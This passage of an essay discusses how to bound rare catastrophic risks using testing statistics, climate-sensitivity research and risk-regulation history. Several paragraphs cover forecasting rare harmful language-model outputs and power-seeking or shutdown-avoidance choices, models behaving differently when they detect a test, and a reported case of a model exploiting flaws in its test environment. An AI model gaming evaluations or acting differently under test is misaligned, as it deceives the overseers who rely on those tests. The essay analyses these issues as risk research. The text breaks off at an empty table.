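The last row also requires an 80 per cent chance that the test will detect the improvement. For deaths, the test would take the hundred cars about 500 years.

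Crashes are so much more common than deaths that a company could find out within months whether its cars crash too often. But a low crash rate bounds the death rate only if one can also bound the proportion of crashes that kill. A self-driving car might have fewer minor collisions than a human driver and still make a rare, lethal mistake that human drivers do not make.

Waymo reports that its driverless cars had covered 170.7 million miles by the end of 2025. Even if nobody had died in those miles, the upper limit on the death rate, at 95 per cent confidence, would be about 1.8 per 100 million miles, which is still above the human rate in 2013. Waymo gathered this evidence in real traffic, so other road users shared the risk of the test. According to RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016), releasing such cars early might help them improve faster and save more lives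 overall, but a crash might cause a backlash severe enough to end the industry.

### Questions too expensive to answer

If the cars were only 5 per cent safer than human drivers, the test driving required in Kalra and Paddock's estimate would rise from 11 billion miles to 215 billion. Small differences are hard to distinguish from chance variation, so halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of trials needed.

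The physicist Alvin Weinberg had noticed the same problem with radiation. In 1972, he introduced the term "trans-science" for questions that people can ask in scientific terms but science cannot answer in practice. One of his examples was whether a very low dose of radiation slightly increases mutations in mice. Later writers usually quote his estimate of the number of mice needed to answer this by experiment as about 8 billion.

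A simpler case shows how such numbers arise. Suppose one newborn mouse in 1,000 has a certain defect, and a low dose of radiation raises that rate by half a per cent. Among a million mice, the dose would add five defects to the usual thousand, but that total commonly varies by about thirty by chance. To detect the effect with 95 per cent confidence, a laboratory would need about 300 million irradiated mice and another 300 million for comparison.

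The effect of the dose on mice is a fixed quantity, but no laboratory can afford to measure it directly. Uncertainty about a fixed quantity can therefore be open-ended in practice if testing is the only available method. The uncertainty becomes bounded if someone finds another method, such as a well-supported theory of how radiation damages cells.

### Getting more from each test

Toxicologists often give animals much higher doses than people receive, because a larger effect can be detected with fewer animals. They then have to assume how the effect shrinks as the dose falls, and checking that assumption at the low dose would take the millions of animals they were trying to avoid using.

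Engineers do something similar in accelerated testing, where they can overload a bearing and use what they know about wear to calculate how long it would last under a normal load. Littlewood and Strigini explain that this rarely works for software because a program usually fails on a particular, unexpected combination of inputs, not from too much stress as a bearing does. Heavier use may help programmers find bugs, but no known formula converts the results into a failure rate under ordinary use.

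Testers can also keep the conditions the same and run the tests faster. Butler and Finelli calculated how much time this would save if each test took a tenth of a second and the software had to meet the same one-in-a-billion requirement for ten hours. A flight control program that handles ten inputs a second would be tested no faster than it normally runs, so the expected wait for a failure is still 1.14 million years. A system that receives one input a day could complete the equivalent test in 1.32 years. They warned that slow systems usually take longer to process each input, and that someone has to check whether every answer is correct.

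A company might also cite evidence from before the test, such as a record of always producing reliable software with its methods. Littlewood and Strigini applied a standard formula to this claim. If an observer starts with no idea how often a method succeeds and sees *n* successes in *n* projects, the probability that the next project succeeds is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes, there is still about an 8 per cent chance that the eleventh project will not succeed. The formula also assumes that the new project resembles the old ones, and nobody has a good measure of similarity between programs.

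Prior evidence is more convincing when a design is simple or differs only slightly from one with a long record. A designer can also make the plant depend less on the software's reliability. Guidelines for the British nuclear industry told assessors never to assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. The plant then needed separate safety mechanisms for the rest of the protection. By the rule of three, about 30,000 tests without a failure are enough to support a limit of 1 in 10,000, and running that many is feasible for many systems. The other mechanisms must not fail for the same reasons as the software, which is easier to argue for a mechanical valve than for a second program.

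### Forecasting rare behaviour from near misses

The rule of three treats every clean test alike, even if some came much closer to failure than others. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked at the AI company Anthropic, tried to use that extra information in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They wanted to predict, from tests on a thousand or fewer requests, how a language model would behave over tens of thousands.

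A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same request can produce different answers. A model might refuse 9,999 times to explain how to make a poison and explain it once. Jones and colleagues call the chance of the unwanted answer the request's "elicitation probability". It may be far below 1 per cent, but researchers can estimate it by repeating the request. They can also calculate the probability of one exact answer directly from the model.

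They then looked at how the highest elicitation probability grows as the number of requests increases. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record highs and lows, suggests a pattern for it. If *Q*(*n*) is the level that only one request in *n* exceeds, then for large *n*

−ln *Q*(*n*) ≈ *C* × *n*^(−*k*)

where *C* and *k* are constants that the researchers estimate from the ten highest results in the test. Each tenfold increase in the number of requests therefore shrinks the logarithm by the same proportion. For example, suppose *Q* is 10⁻⁹ for a hundred requests and 10⁻⁶ for a thousand. The exponent has shrunk by a third, so it should shrink to 4 for ten thousand requests and to about 2.7 for a hundred thousand. The forecast for a hundred thousand requests is then about 1 in 460, although the highest probability in the test might have been only one in a million.

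For the main experiment, Jones and colleagues chose ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. They had a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained only to be helpful write 100,000 requests for instructions on each one. They used sets of 100, 500 or 1,000 requests to predict the highest elicitation probability in separate sets of 10,000 to 90,000. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both.

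Across all these settings, 72 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. When the researchers used 900 requests to predict the result for 90,000, the proportion was 86 per cent. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the results instead of only the highest ten, had larger errors on average.

The errors were still large. Across all settings, the average error was 1.7 on a logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72 per cent, the remaining 28 per cent must have been wrong by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. The forecasts were also too low 34 per cent of the time, whereas a 95 per cent upper limit should be too low at most 5 per cent of the time. The method therefore gives a useful warning but not a bound. A developer could add a margin for error, and Jones and colleagues list uncertainty estimates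 among the improvements they would like.

They also tried more realistic measurements. They sampled 100 or more answers to each of 10,000 requests and checked for a keyword that suggested useful instructions, instead of calculating the probability of one exact sentence. In 75 per cent of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether any request would succeed more than half the time. In another experiment, they gave a model 100,000 different sets of background instructions, such as telling it to act as a medical or sales assistant. They asked it multiple-choice questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. Their predictions of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by an average of 5 percentage points. The average error was 14 points in the cases that matter most, where no instructions in the small test had made the bad choice more likely than not.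 The researchers cautioned that a model's multiple-choice answers may not match what it does in more open-ended situations.

The main doubt is whether the pattern continues at larger numbers of requests. Jones and colleagues checked it for up to about a thousand times as many requests as they had tested, but companies handle billions. They expected the pattern to hold for billions of requests, but thought that checking would cost too much. An unusual kind of request could break the pattern. If one request in 50,000 uses a trick that works far better than the others, a test of 1,000 requests has only a 2 per cent chance of including one, and the ten highest results may not reveal that the trick exists.

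### Tests that resemble use

All these methods assume that the tests are a fair sample of the conditions of use, and that neither the system nor those conditions change. Lorenzo Strigini wrote that the inference in the RAND calculation works "assuming invariance in a system and the way it is used" (quoted in Derek Jones's mailing-list post *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, 2025). A company that took 12.5 years to drive 275 million miles would almost certainly change its software along the way, so the total would cover many different systems.

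The assumption can fail even when nothing changes. Littlewood and Strigini note that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another because people use it differently. Ten thousand tests provide much less evidence if most are slight variations on a few hundred ideas. The assumption also fails if a model behaves differently when it detects a test, or if users change their requests once they learn what works. Jones and colleagues did not study such changes, although they noted that real attackers may adapt to the model.

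The most representative tests come from actual use, so Kalra and Paddock recommend pilot studies before widespread release, along with regulations designed to change as the evidence comes in. Even a successful pilot supports only a modest expansion. If a system completes a million uses without failure, the rule of three still allows up to three expected failures in the next million. That may be acceptable for failures that people can survive and repair. For an irreversible harm, a regulator might want the expected number of failures at each stage to be at most 0.03, even if the failure rate is as high as the rule allows. Each stage could then add only 1 per cent to the total number of uses. Getting from ten thousand uses to a billion would take nearly 1,200 stages, all without failure.

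## When more data does not narrow the range

A regulator who lets a technology expand in stages relies on each stage to reduce the uncertainty. A theorem of probability supports this expectation, but its guarantee is weaker than people often assume.

### What the theorem promises

Statisticians measure how spread out a belief is by its variance, the average squared distance from the mean. Suppose an observer wants to know a fixed quantity *θ* and is about to collect data *X*. According to the law of total variance,

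Var(*θ*) = average of Var(*θ* given *X*) + Var(mean of *θ* given *X*)

The left-hand side is the variance before the data arrive. The first term on the right is the expected variance afterwards, averaged over all possible data. The last term measures how far the best estimate is likely to move. Because this term cannot be negative, the data never increase the expected variance, and they reduce it whenever they might change the best estimate.

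This is true only on average. It also assumes that the quantity stays fixed, that the observer can give every possibility an exact probability, and that the observer's model of how the data arise is correct.

### Surprising results

A laboratory can learn something important from a test and be less sure of the answer than before. Suppose it thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that a new material is toxic, and its test gives the right answer 95 per cent of the time, whether or not the material is toxic. A positive result is then 19 times as likely if the material is toxic as if it is not. The odds of toxicity were 1 to 19 before the test, so a positive result makes them even, a probability of 50 per cent. For a yes-or-no question with probability *p*, the variance is *p*(1 − *p*), which rises from 0.0475 to 0.25.

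The test still helps on average. It comes back positive only 9.5 per cent of the time, and a negative result lowers the probability of toxicity to about 0.3 per cent. The expected variance after the test is 0.026, little more than half what it was before. After a positive result, the laboratory can test again. A second positive result would raise the probability to 95 per cent and a negative one would return it to 5 per cent, provided the errors in the two tests are independent.

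A range that widens after an experiment is weak evidence that research cannot bound the danger. People may have been too confident before the experiment, or they may have been reasonably confident and got an unlikely result.

### Quantities that drift

Suppose an engineer measures a quantity once a day, and each measurement has an error variance of 1. If the quantity is fixed, averaging *n* measurements reduces the variance to 1/*n*, which is 0.01 after a hundred days. Now suppose that the quantity also takes a random step every day, with variance *q*. Yesterday's estimate is out of date by one step, so the engineer has to add *q* to its variance before using it. If *P* is the variance after one day's measurement, the best way of combining the old estimate with the next measurement gives a variance of

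(*P* + *q*) / (*P* + *q* + 1)

When *q* is 1, the variance is 1 after the first measurement, 0.67 after the second and 0.625 after the third. It then settles at about 0.62, however long the engineer keeps measuring. When *q* is 4, it settles at about 0.83. A lifetime of daily measurements therefore gives about as precise an estimate as 1.6 measurements of a fixed quantity when *q* is 1, and about 1.2 when *q* is 4.

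Measuring more often lowers this floor. A hundred measurements a day would bring it to about 0.01 when *q* is 1. But the engineer would know only the present value, and a safety decision usually concerns the future. Even if the engineer knew today's value exactly, a forecast would have a variance of 1 for tomorrow and 30 for thirty days from now.

The example also simplifies the problem by assuming that the engineer knows how fast the quantity drifts. When people respond to a technology, that speed can change too.

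### Evidence of unknown relevance

In a hypothetical factory, half the valves are defective and half have a blue mark, but nobody knows whether the mark is related to the defects. If an inspector picks a valve at random without looking, the chance that it is defective is exactly 50 per cent. If she then sees that it has a blue mark, the chance could be anywhere from 0 to 100 per cent, because any proportion of the marked valves could be defective. The range would be just as wide if she saw no mark.

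Statisticians call this effect dilation. It can arise when people describe their uncertainty with a range of probabilities instead of a single number. The inspector seems to be better off without the new information. Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994) point out in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference* that dilation conflicts with the familiar Bayesian result that free information is worth having before a final decision.

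The law of total variance still applies to each possible relationship between marks and defects. If every marked valve is defective, for example, an inspector who sees a mark can be certain that the valve is defective. But the inspector does not know which relationship holds, and a mark could make a defect either more or less likely.

The problem comes partly from the choice of updating rule. *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (2017) explains that anyone who uses ranges of probabilities must choose a rule for updating them, and that this choice involves an assumption about why information is missing. An inspector who assumes that the mark is irrelevant can keep her 50 per cent, but the observation gives her no reason to assume this. Updating can also produce the opposite fault to widening, called contraction, in which the range narrows whatever one observes.

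She could take some marked valves apart instead. If thirty in a row are sound, the rule of three limits the proportion of defects among marked valves to about 10 per cent. Under fairly mild conditions, people who start with different beliefs come to agree as evidence accumulates. But Stewart and Nielsen, in *Distention for Sets of Probabilities*, cite the reply by Seidenfeld and his co-authors that the short run often matters more, as it does for a regulator who has to decide next month.

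A safety test has the same weakness as the blue mark if nobody has checked how its results relate to failures in service.

### Learning the wrong thing

The most harmful case is a wrong model, because the stated range narrows as expected while the estimate moves away from the truth. Suppose a thermometer reads one degree too high without its user knowing. The user's first guess at the temperature is exactly right, with a variance of 1, and each reading has a random error with a variance of 1. On average, the estimate will be 0.5 degrees too high after one reading, 0.9 after nine and 0.99 after ninety-nine. By then the user's standard deviation (the square root of the variance) is 0.1 degrees, so the true temperature is about ten standard deviations from the estimate and looks practically impossible.

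Climate researchers call it negative learning when new information moves scientific opinion away from the right answer over time. They suspect it has affected forecasts of energy use and population, and the study of the West Antarctic ice sheet.

The ozone layer is perhaps the clearest case. In the early 1980s, better measurements of chemical reaction rates led modellers to predict that chlorofluorocarbons, then used in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy less ozone than feared a few years earlier. In 1985, British scientists reported that much of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing every spring. The models had left out reactions on the surfaces of cloud particles in the very cold polar air. The new measurements were good, but they could not correct that omission, just as more precise work on lithium-6 would not have corrected the yield prediction for Castle Bravo.

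Researchers can look for this kind of error. *New priorities for climate science and climate economics in the 2020s* argues that climate predictions based on a limited set of models are likely to be too narrow. One remedy is to run a model many times while varying physical settings whose exact values are unknown. In the short term, this may well increase the estimated uncertainty, because the earlier ranges left out possibilities that nobody had tried. A funder who judged such research by whether the range had narrowed would reward studies that leave those possibilities out.

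### The dismal theorem

People can hope to correct these problems by repeating the test, measuring more often, taking valves apart or replacing the thermometer. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) argued for what he called the dismal theorem, which holds that for some dangers no finite amount of data is enough, even if the quantity is fixed and the model is right.

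The economist Martin Weitzman asked how much people today should give up to provide one extra unit of consumption in about two centuries. The answer depends on how poor people will be by then, since an extra loaf is worth more to someone who is starving. Economists often assume that an extra unit becomes four times as valuable when consumption halves, which implies that its value grows without limit as consumption approaches zero.

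Future consumption is uncertain, and so is the scale of that uncertainty, which researchers estimate from a limited number of observations, *n*. If they knew the scale, very large losses might be extremely improbable, as they are under a bell curve. Because they don't, they must average over every scale the data allow, including some that are enormous and very unlikely. The average has a fat tail, meaning that probability falls relatively slowly as losses get larger. If *y* is the size of the loss on a logarithmic scale, its probability eventually falls in proportion to 1/*y*ⁿ⁺ᵏ, where *k* represents the strength of prior knowledge. The value of an extra unit of consumption grows as e²ʸ, which eventually outpaces the fall in probability.

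For *n* + *k* = 10, the table shows the probability of each loss relative to that of the smallest loss, and the value of an extra unit relative to its value today.

| Loss (*y*) | Consumption left | Relative probability | Value of an extra unit | Probability × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37 per cent | 1 | 7.4 | 7.4 |
| 5 | 0.7 per cent | 1 in 10 million | 22,000 | 0.002 |
| 10 | 0.005 per cent | 1 in 10 billion | 490 million | 0.05 |
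| 20 | 2 billionths | 1 in 10 trillion | 2 × 10¹⁷ | 23,000 |

After the second row, the product starts to grow and never stops, so the sum over all possible losses is infinite. An analyst who stopped at that row would wrongly conclude that larger losses hardly matter. More data delay this growth but do not prevent it. When *n* + *k* is 100, the product falls until *y* reaches 50.

The theorem concerns the expected value of an extra unit of consumption, though people sometimes summarise it as saying that the expected loss is infinite. It holds only in the limit as the possible loss becomes unbounded. Weitzman showed that if consumption cannot fall below some floor, enough data will bring the estimate to its true value, but he complained that the answer then depends heavily on the floor. With a floor at 1 per cent of today's consumption, an extra unit can be worth at most 10,000 times what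 it is worth today, and with a floor at 0.1 per cent, the limit is a million times. Weitzman derived his floor from how much people would pay to reduce the risk of ruin, and he doubted that anyone could estimate this to better than a factor of ten.

In his view, the only legitimate way to avoid the problem is to know beforehand that the total damage is limited, for instance because the danger affects only a small part of what a society owns.

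Weitzman applied the theorem to climate sensitivity, the warming that would eventually follow a doubling of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. He averaged the upper-tail estimates from 22 published studies, which gave about a 5 per cent chance of a sensitivity above 7°C and a 1 per cent chance of one above 10°C. After roughly allowing for the greenhouse gases that warming could release from thawing soils, he settled on a 5 per cent chance of more than 10°C and a 1 per cent chance of more than 20°C. He called these figures "unbelievably crude ballpark estimates" and considered their crudeness central to his argument.

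### What the theorem assumes

The economist William Nordhaus replied the same year in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009). He agreed that the choice of probability distribution mattered but thought the theorem held only under limited conditions. He developed his objections in a 2010 draft, *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*.

One objection was that nobody values consumption in the way the theorem requires. If an extra unit of consumption became infinitely valuable as consumption approached zero, a society should be willing to spend $10 trillion on deflecting an asteroid even if its chance of hitting Earth were 1 in 10¹'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰. But societies tolerate tiny risks of ruin when prevention is extremely expensive. The table supports this objection. The product returns to its first-row value only when consumption has fallen below a millionth of today's level, and everyone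 would have starved before then.

Weitzman had anticipated this objection, and replied that a limit on the value of consumption only replaces infinity with a very large number that depends on the limit. He was right that the number may be uncomfortably sensitive to it. But with a limit, a fat tail alone no longer determines which danger justifies more spending. A danger with a thin tail and a high chance of fairly bad outcomes can justify more than one with a fat tail and a low chance of terrible outcomes.

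Nordhaus also examined how fat the tail of real economic disasters has been. He looked at falls in output over ten-year periods in 188 countries from 1950 to 2007. Output fell by more than half in 1.1 per cent of cases, usually because of war or turmoil in commodity prices. In his simplified version of the theorem, this tail was too thin to produce an infinite result unless people were much more averse to risk than they normally appear to be. Halving consumption would have to make an extra unit of it about 16 times as valuable, instead of four times.

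This evidence is weaker than Nordhaus's first objection. He assumed a fat tail for the level of consumption, whereas Weitzman assumed one for its logarithm, which makes extreme losses far more likely. The record also consists of countries that collapsed while the rest of the world could still trade with them and send aid.

In his third argument, Nordhaus tried to bound climate sensitivity itself. Ice cores from Vostok in Antarctica record about 400,000 years of temperature and carbon dioxide, and the two rise and fall together. Carbon dioxide warms the planet, but warming also releases carbon dioxide, so the correlation exaggerates how much of the warming the gas causes. Nordhaus therefore treated the sensitivity implied by the correlation as an upper limit. After he allowed for the poles warming more than the rest of the planet, this limit came to about 11°C per doubling of carbon dioxide,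 and he suggested ignoring values above about 12°C.

His reasoning resembles that of the physicists who assumed the largest possible cross section for nitrogen, but it is less secure because it relies on the climate responding to future warming much as it did during the ice ages. Weitzman quoted a warning from a commentary in *Science* that a world 4°C warmer would be so unlike anything we can observe that it is hard to say where the warming would stop.

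Nordhaus found a simpler mistake in Weitzman's use of the 22 studies, which was to average their upper limits. If one study has ten observations and another has ten thousand, this gives a far wider range than the larger study alone would justify. The correct method is to combine the evidence first and then calculate the limits. Weitzman's average would be correct only if all the studies had used the same data and so added nothing to one another.

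### How the range for climate sensitivity finally narrowed

A report for the US National Academy of Sciences in 1979 put climate sensitivity between 1.5 and 4.5°C. In 2007 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, raised the lower end to 2°C. In 2013 it moved the lower end back to 1.5°C, after studies of recent warming pointed to lower values. The range was then the same as in 1979, after 34 years of satellite observations, faster computers and additional warming. In 2021 the IPCC narrowed it to between 2.5 and 4°C, half its former width.

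The upper end was hard to lower partly because of how feedbacks work. Without them, a doubling of carbon dioxide would cause about 1.2°C of warming. But warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat, and melting ice exposes darker ground, which absorbs more sunlight. If feedbacks supply a share *g* of the final warming, the sensitivity is

*S* = 1.2 / (1 − *g*)

With *g* at 0.6, the sensitivity is 3°C. It falls to 2.4°C if *g* is 0.5, but rises to 4°C if *g* is 0.7 and to 6°C if *g* is 0.8. A modest, symmetrical uncertainty about the feedbacks therefore produces a long tail of high sensitivities, as Weitzman noted from work by Gerard Roe and Marcia Baker. Scientists could learn a good deal about feedbacks and still have difficulty ruling out 6°C.

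In *An assessment of Earth's climate sensitivity using multiple lines of evidence*, Sherwood, Webb and colleagues (2020) made progress by combining evidence from the physics of individual feedbacks, the warming recorded since the nineteenth century, and much older climates. They found that a sensitivity below 2°C was hard to reconcile with any of the three.

The strongest evidence against a climate sensitivity above 4.5°C came from past climates, especially the coldest part of the last ice age, about 20,000 years ago. The air then held about a third less carbon dioxide than before industrialisation, and large ice sheets reflected sunlight into space. If the climate were extremely sensitive, these changes should have made the planet considerably colder than the geological evidence suggests it was. A longer record of modern temperatures would not have provided this check.

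Sherwood and colleagues used Bayesian statistics to combine the evidence, which is roughly what Nordhaus had said Weitzman should do. Suppose each of three lines of evidence is three times as likely if the sensitivity is 3°C as if it is 6°C. None would be convincing alone, but together they favour 3°C by a factor of 27 if their errors are independent. The errors in a thermometer record have little to do with those in the chemistry of ancient sediments, so independence is easier to defend here than for three studies of the same record.

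One calculation gave a 66 per cent probability that climate sensitivity lies between 2.6 and 3.9°C. The range stayed within 2.3 to 4.5°C when the researchers changed some of their assumptions to see how much the result depended on them.

This is considerable progress, but the range is not the kind of bound that a regulator of a catastrophic risk would need. A 66 per cent range leaves a one-in-three chance that the true value lies outside it. If that chance is split evenly above and below the range, there is about a one-in-six chance that the sensitivity is above 3.9°C. Weitzman had read the IPCC's 2007 range as leaving about the same chance of a value above 4.5°C, so the upper tail has moved down. But the narrower range does not show how likely a sensitivity of 6°C or more is, which is the probability that matters most to someone worried about catastrophe.

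Climate sensitivity was a favourable case for research, because it is close to a fixed property of the planet and several independent kinds of evidence bear on it. Even so, the range took more than forty years to narrow, while people kept adding carbon dioxide to the air. Even with an exact value, we would not know how warm the world will become, because that also depends on how much fuel people burn. At 3°C per doubling, twice the pre-industrial amount of carbon dioxide eventually causes about 3°C of warming, and four times the amount causes about 6°C.

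## When the danger changes as the technology spreads

Many dangers change as more people use a technology, so a bound from small tests may be correct at the time and wrong a few years later. By contrast, a doubling of carbon dioxide warms the planet by much the same amount whoever burns the fuel.

### How wider use undoes a test

A bound from testing is reliable only if the tests resemble actual use, but customers often find uses that the testers never tried. In the 1990s, American doctors prescribed the diet drugs fenfluramine and phentermine together, although the regulator had approved them only separately. US prescriptions for the two drugs passed 18 million in 1996. The next year, doctors reported heart-valve disease in 24 women who had taken the combination, and the manufacturer soon withdrew fenfluramine.

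A new use can account for most of the risk while it is still uncommon. Suppose a product fails once in a million uses of the kind its developer tested, and once in a thousand uses of a new kind. If the new kind makes up 1 per cent of all use, the overall failure rate is about 11 in a million, eleven times the tested rate.

Attackers also undermine the assumption that failures happen by chance at a steady rate. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous instructions in response to one ordinary request in a million, on average. An attacker who finds a request that works can repeat it and publish it for others. The more people rely on a system, the more an attacker gains by looking for its weaknesses. Evolution can also raise the failure rate as a technology spreads. At one London hospital, the share of staphylococcus strains that resisted penicillin rose from about 14 per cent in 1946 to more than half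 in 1948, because heavy use of the drug favoured the bacteria that survived it.

When people or machines affect one another, testing them separately does not show what happens when many act at once. London's Millennium Bridge, a footbridge over the Thames, swayed sideways when crowds crossed it on its opening day in June 2000. Walkers adjusted their steps to the movement, which pushed the bridge further. When engineers later sent growing numbers of people across one span, it barely moved until there were about 160 of them, and then the swaying increased quickly. Tests with one person at a time would not have revealed the fault, however many were run.

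Once engineers understood the feedback on the bridge, they could calculate how much damping it needed. Most social systems allow no such calculation, including the society that Kasirzadeh imagines slowly declining under many small AI harms. Andrus, Dean and colleagues (2021) give a more ordinary example in *AI Development for the Public Interest*. Designers of automated vehicles can model how one car merges in front of another, but the effect of whole fleets on congestion and on how much people choose to travel needs separate study.

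As people come to depend on a technology, its failures do more harm, even if they are no more frequent. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. If only a handful of offices had used the software, the same fault would have been a nuisance. A developer who tests a product while customers can still fall back on their old methods will underestimate the damage the product can do once customers have abandoned those methods.

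Finally, test results are a poor guide to how a system will behave in use if it behaves differently during the test. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and run more cleanly during it. On the road, they emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. AI models can behave differently in tests without anyone deliberately programming them to. When METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model sometimes exploited flaws in the test environment to find the expected answer instead of doing the task.

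### Too early to know, too late to control

In 1980, the British historian of science David Collingridge described the difficulty this creates for governments. They can easily change a technology early in its life, but nobody knows enough about its effects then to say what should change. By the time the effects are clear, people have built businesses and habits around the technology and resist control.

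In *Social Control of Technological Risks* (2016), the legal scholar Edward Parson examined how often this happens. He thought the strongest version of Collingridge's dilemma, that control is always impossible, was plainly false, because industrial democracies have reduced many kinds of pollution and prevented many accidents. The remaining question is which dangers they managed well, and why.

Parson found that a new technology is often fairly easy to regulate if it causes harm in a familiar way. A factory may use a novel process, but chemists already know what its sulphur emissions will do. Regulators still tend to act late, letting millions of dirty cars onto the road before they begin to clean them up. Parson points out that this counts as success only if the environment can recover.

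Much harder cases arise when a substance that everyone thought harmless turns out to do damage by a mechanism nobody knew. Smog from car exhausts and ozone loss from chlorofluorocarbons are both examples. The scientific claim is new, so people can honestly doubt it, and the industry that stands to lose is already large and has reasons to encourage that doubt. Parson also cites work on fisheries by Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters, who argued that when the safe catch is uncertain, political pressure leads officials to allow a larger one. The same pressure could affect any disputed bound on a danger.

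Technologies whose danger depends mainly on how people respond to them are another hard case. Parson's examples include smartphones and the genetic enhancement of children. Even a simple improvement can change behaviour. People with more fuel-efficient cars, for example, drive further and use up as much as a third of the fuel they would have saved. People can respond to a general-purpose technology in many more ways. Parson adds that a single name, such as "artificial intelligence" or "nanotechnology", can cover activities with such different risks that one rule for all of them is bound to restrict some harmless work and miss some dangerous work.

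### Why research was easier to control

Parson's better-managed cases include three in which the extreme danger came from research itself: early genetic engineering, experiments that made influenza viruses more transmissible, and particle colliders. In all three, very little was known about the danger, but control over the research was unusually strong. Public agencies funded much of the work and could attach conditions. The researchers belonged to small, expert networks that could debate the danger in detail. Collider physicists did not even need a moratorium, because only two machines could run the experiments and both took years to build.

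He conceded that, since nobody could reliably estimate the dangers beforehand, the assessments may have been closer to a ritual than to a real test, and humanity may have been lucky. He described the available limits on the probability of catastrophe as very weak at best. That is fair for some of the limits on strangelets but too harsh for black holes at the Large Hadron Collider, where the survival of white dwarfs is much stronger evidence of safety.

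Calling AI development "research" would not by itself give governments this kind of control over it. The control Parson describes came from dependence on public money and from a gap between the experiment and any product. Private companies pay for most of the leading AI work, and they can offer a new model to millions of people soon after training it.

In nuclear power and aviation, strong control can make up for limited knowledge. Operators cannot foresee every route to an accident, so they install several layers of protection, train staff to expect failures, and share lessons among a modest number of similar plants or aircraft. Parson cites an estimate that Chernobyl killed about 35 people soon after the accident and will eventually cause about 4,000 cancer deaths. He compares this with 13,200 deaths from American coal power in 2010 alone, and suggests that the United States could replace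 its coal plants with Soviet reactors, suffer three Chernobyls a year, and still save thousands of lives. Those figures give a saving of only about 1,100 lives a year, though it would have been more than 11,000 in 2004, when coal caused more deaths. Parson acknowledges that a few decades may be too short to judge the danger of rare disasters.

### Local damage and ruin

*The Precautionary Principle* (Taleb, Read and colleagues, 2014) classifies dangers by whether the damage would stay where it began. Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former options trader who writes about rare events, and his co-authors would manage local dangers by ordinary means, weighing costs against benefits. They put nuclear power in this group, at least on a limited scale. They reserved the precautionary principle, which places the burden of proof on those who want to proceed, for what they called ruin, meaning harm that could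 spread through a whole system and end it.

Over a long enough period, a small yearly risk of ruin leads to near-certain ruin unless people reduce it quickly enough. At a constant risk of 1 in 1,000 a year, a society has less than a 1 per cent chance of surviving for five thousand years. If the risk instead starts at 1 in 1,000 a year and falls by 1 per cent of its value each year, the yearly risks add up to at most 10 per cent, however long the society lasts. Taleb could answer that nobody learns from ruin, because it can happen only once. But people can learn from smaller failures of the same kind, if there are any.

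Taleb and colleagues applied their principle to genetically modified crops. They argued that modified plants can spread beyond anyone's control and that farmers across the world plant the same few varieties, so an unforeseen flaw could threaten the global food supply. In traditional breeding, by contrast, they said changes happen gradually and many of the failures die out naturally while they are still local.

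Critics of this argument can point to the record of traditional breeding. In 1970, a fungus destroyed about 15 per cent of the American maize crop because most of the country's hybrid maize shared an inherited weakness that breeders had introduced by conventional means. If the danger is uniform planting, a rule against genetic modification misses some of it and forbids some crops that would not add to it. Breeders have also used radiation and chemicals for decades to produce random mutations, which change a plant's genes less predictably than inserting a chosen gene does. And giving up a disease-resistant crop carries a risk to the food supply.

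*Genetically Engineered Crops* (2016), a review by the US National Academies, found no substantiated evidence that the crops then on sale were riskier to human health than conventional ones. It also found no conclusive evidence that they had caused environmental problems, although weeds had evolved resistance to the herbicides used with them. These findings answer many ordinary concerns about the crops but are weak evidence against a rare, global disaster. By the rule of three, twenty years without ruin put an upper limit of about 15 per cent on the chance of ruin each year. The better argument against Taleb is that his case needs an explanation of how an inserted gene would bring down many unrelated crops at once. Most of the proposed routes depend on uniform planting, which governments can restrict directly.

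Despite these objections, the distinction between local and system-wide harm still matters, because it determines whether a society can safely learn from a trial. If a crop fails in one valley, other valleys remain for comparison. Some technologies cannot be confined in this way, so a trial would leave no unaffected place to compare.

### When the test is the deployment

Solar geoengineering would cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight, most likely with a haze of tiny droplets in the stratosphere. Robock, Bunzl and colleagues argued in *A Test for Geoengineering?* (2010) that nobody can test its effect on the climate without deploying it at nearly full scale.

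They gave two reasons. First, engineers could spray a small amount into clean air and watch droplets form, but in a real programme new material would enter an existing haze, and some of it would enlarge the droplets already there instead of forming new ones. Larger droplets reflect less sunlight for their weight and fall out sooner. To measure this effect, researchers would need an existing haze, which winds would carry around the world. Second, temperature and rainfall vary naturally from year to year, and a small cooling would be indistinguishable from this variation. The test would therefore have to be large and last for about a decade, and by then it could have disrupted food production on a large scale.

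Part of the evidence comes from the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo, which produced a haze that cooled the world by about 0.5°C the following year. But a single eruption does not show how droplets behave in a haze that people keep replenishing, or how the climate responds to decades of cooling.

In *Can We Test Geoengineering?* (2011), MacMynowski, Keith and colleagues replied that a smaller test could still measure some of the climate's response, because a longer test can make up for a weaker signal. A simplified calculation shows how far this goes. Suppose the average temperature varies at random from year to year with a standard deviation *s*, and researchers compare *n* years of spraying with *n* years without it. The difference between the two averages has a standard error of

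*s* × √(2/*n*)

A cooling *c* must be at least roughly twice this error to count as a detection, which requires an *n* of at least 8 × (*s*/*c*)². The global average might vary by 0.1°C and the average for one region by 0.5°C.

| Cooling during the test | Years of spraying to detect it globally | Years of spraying to detect it in one region |
|---|---|---|
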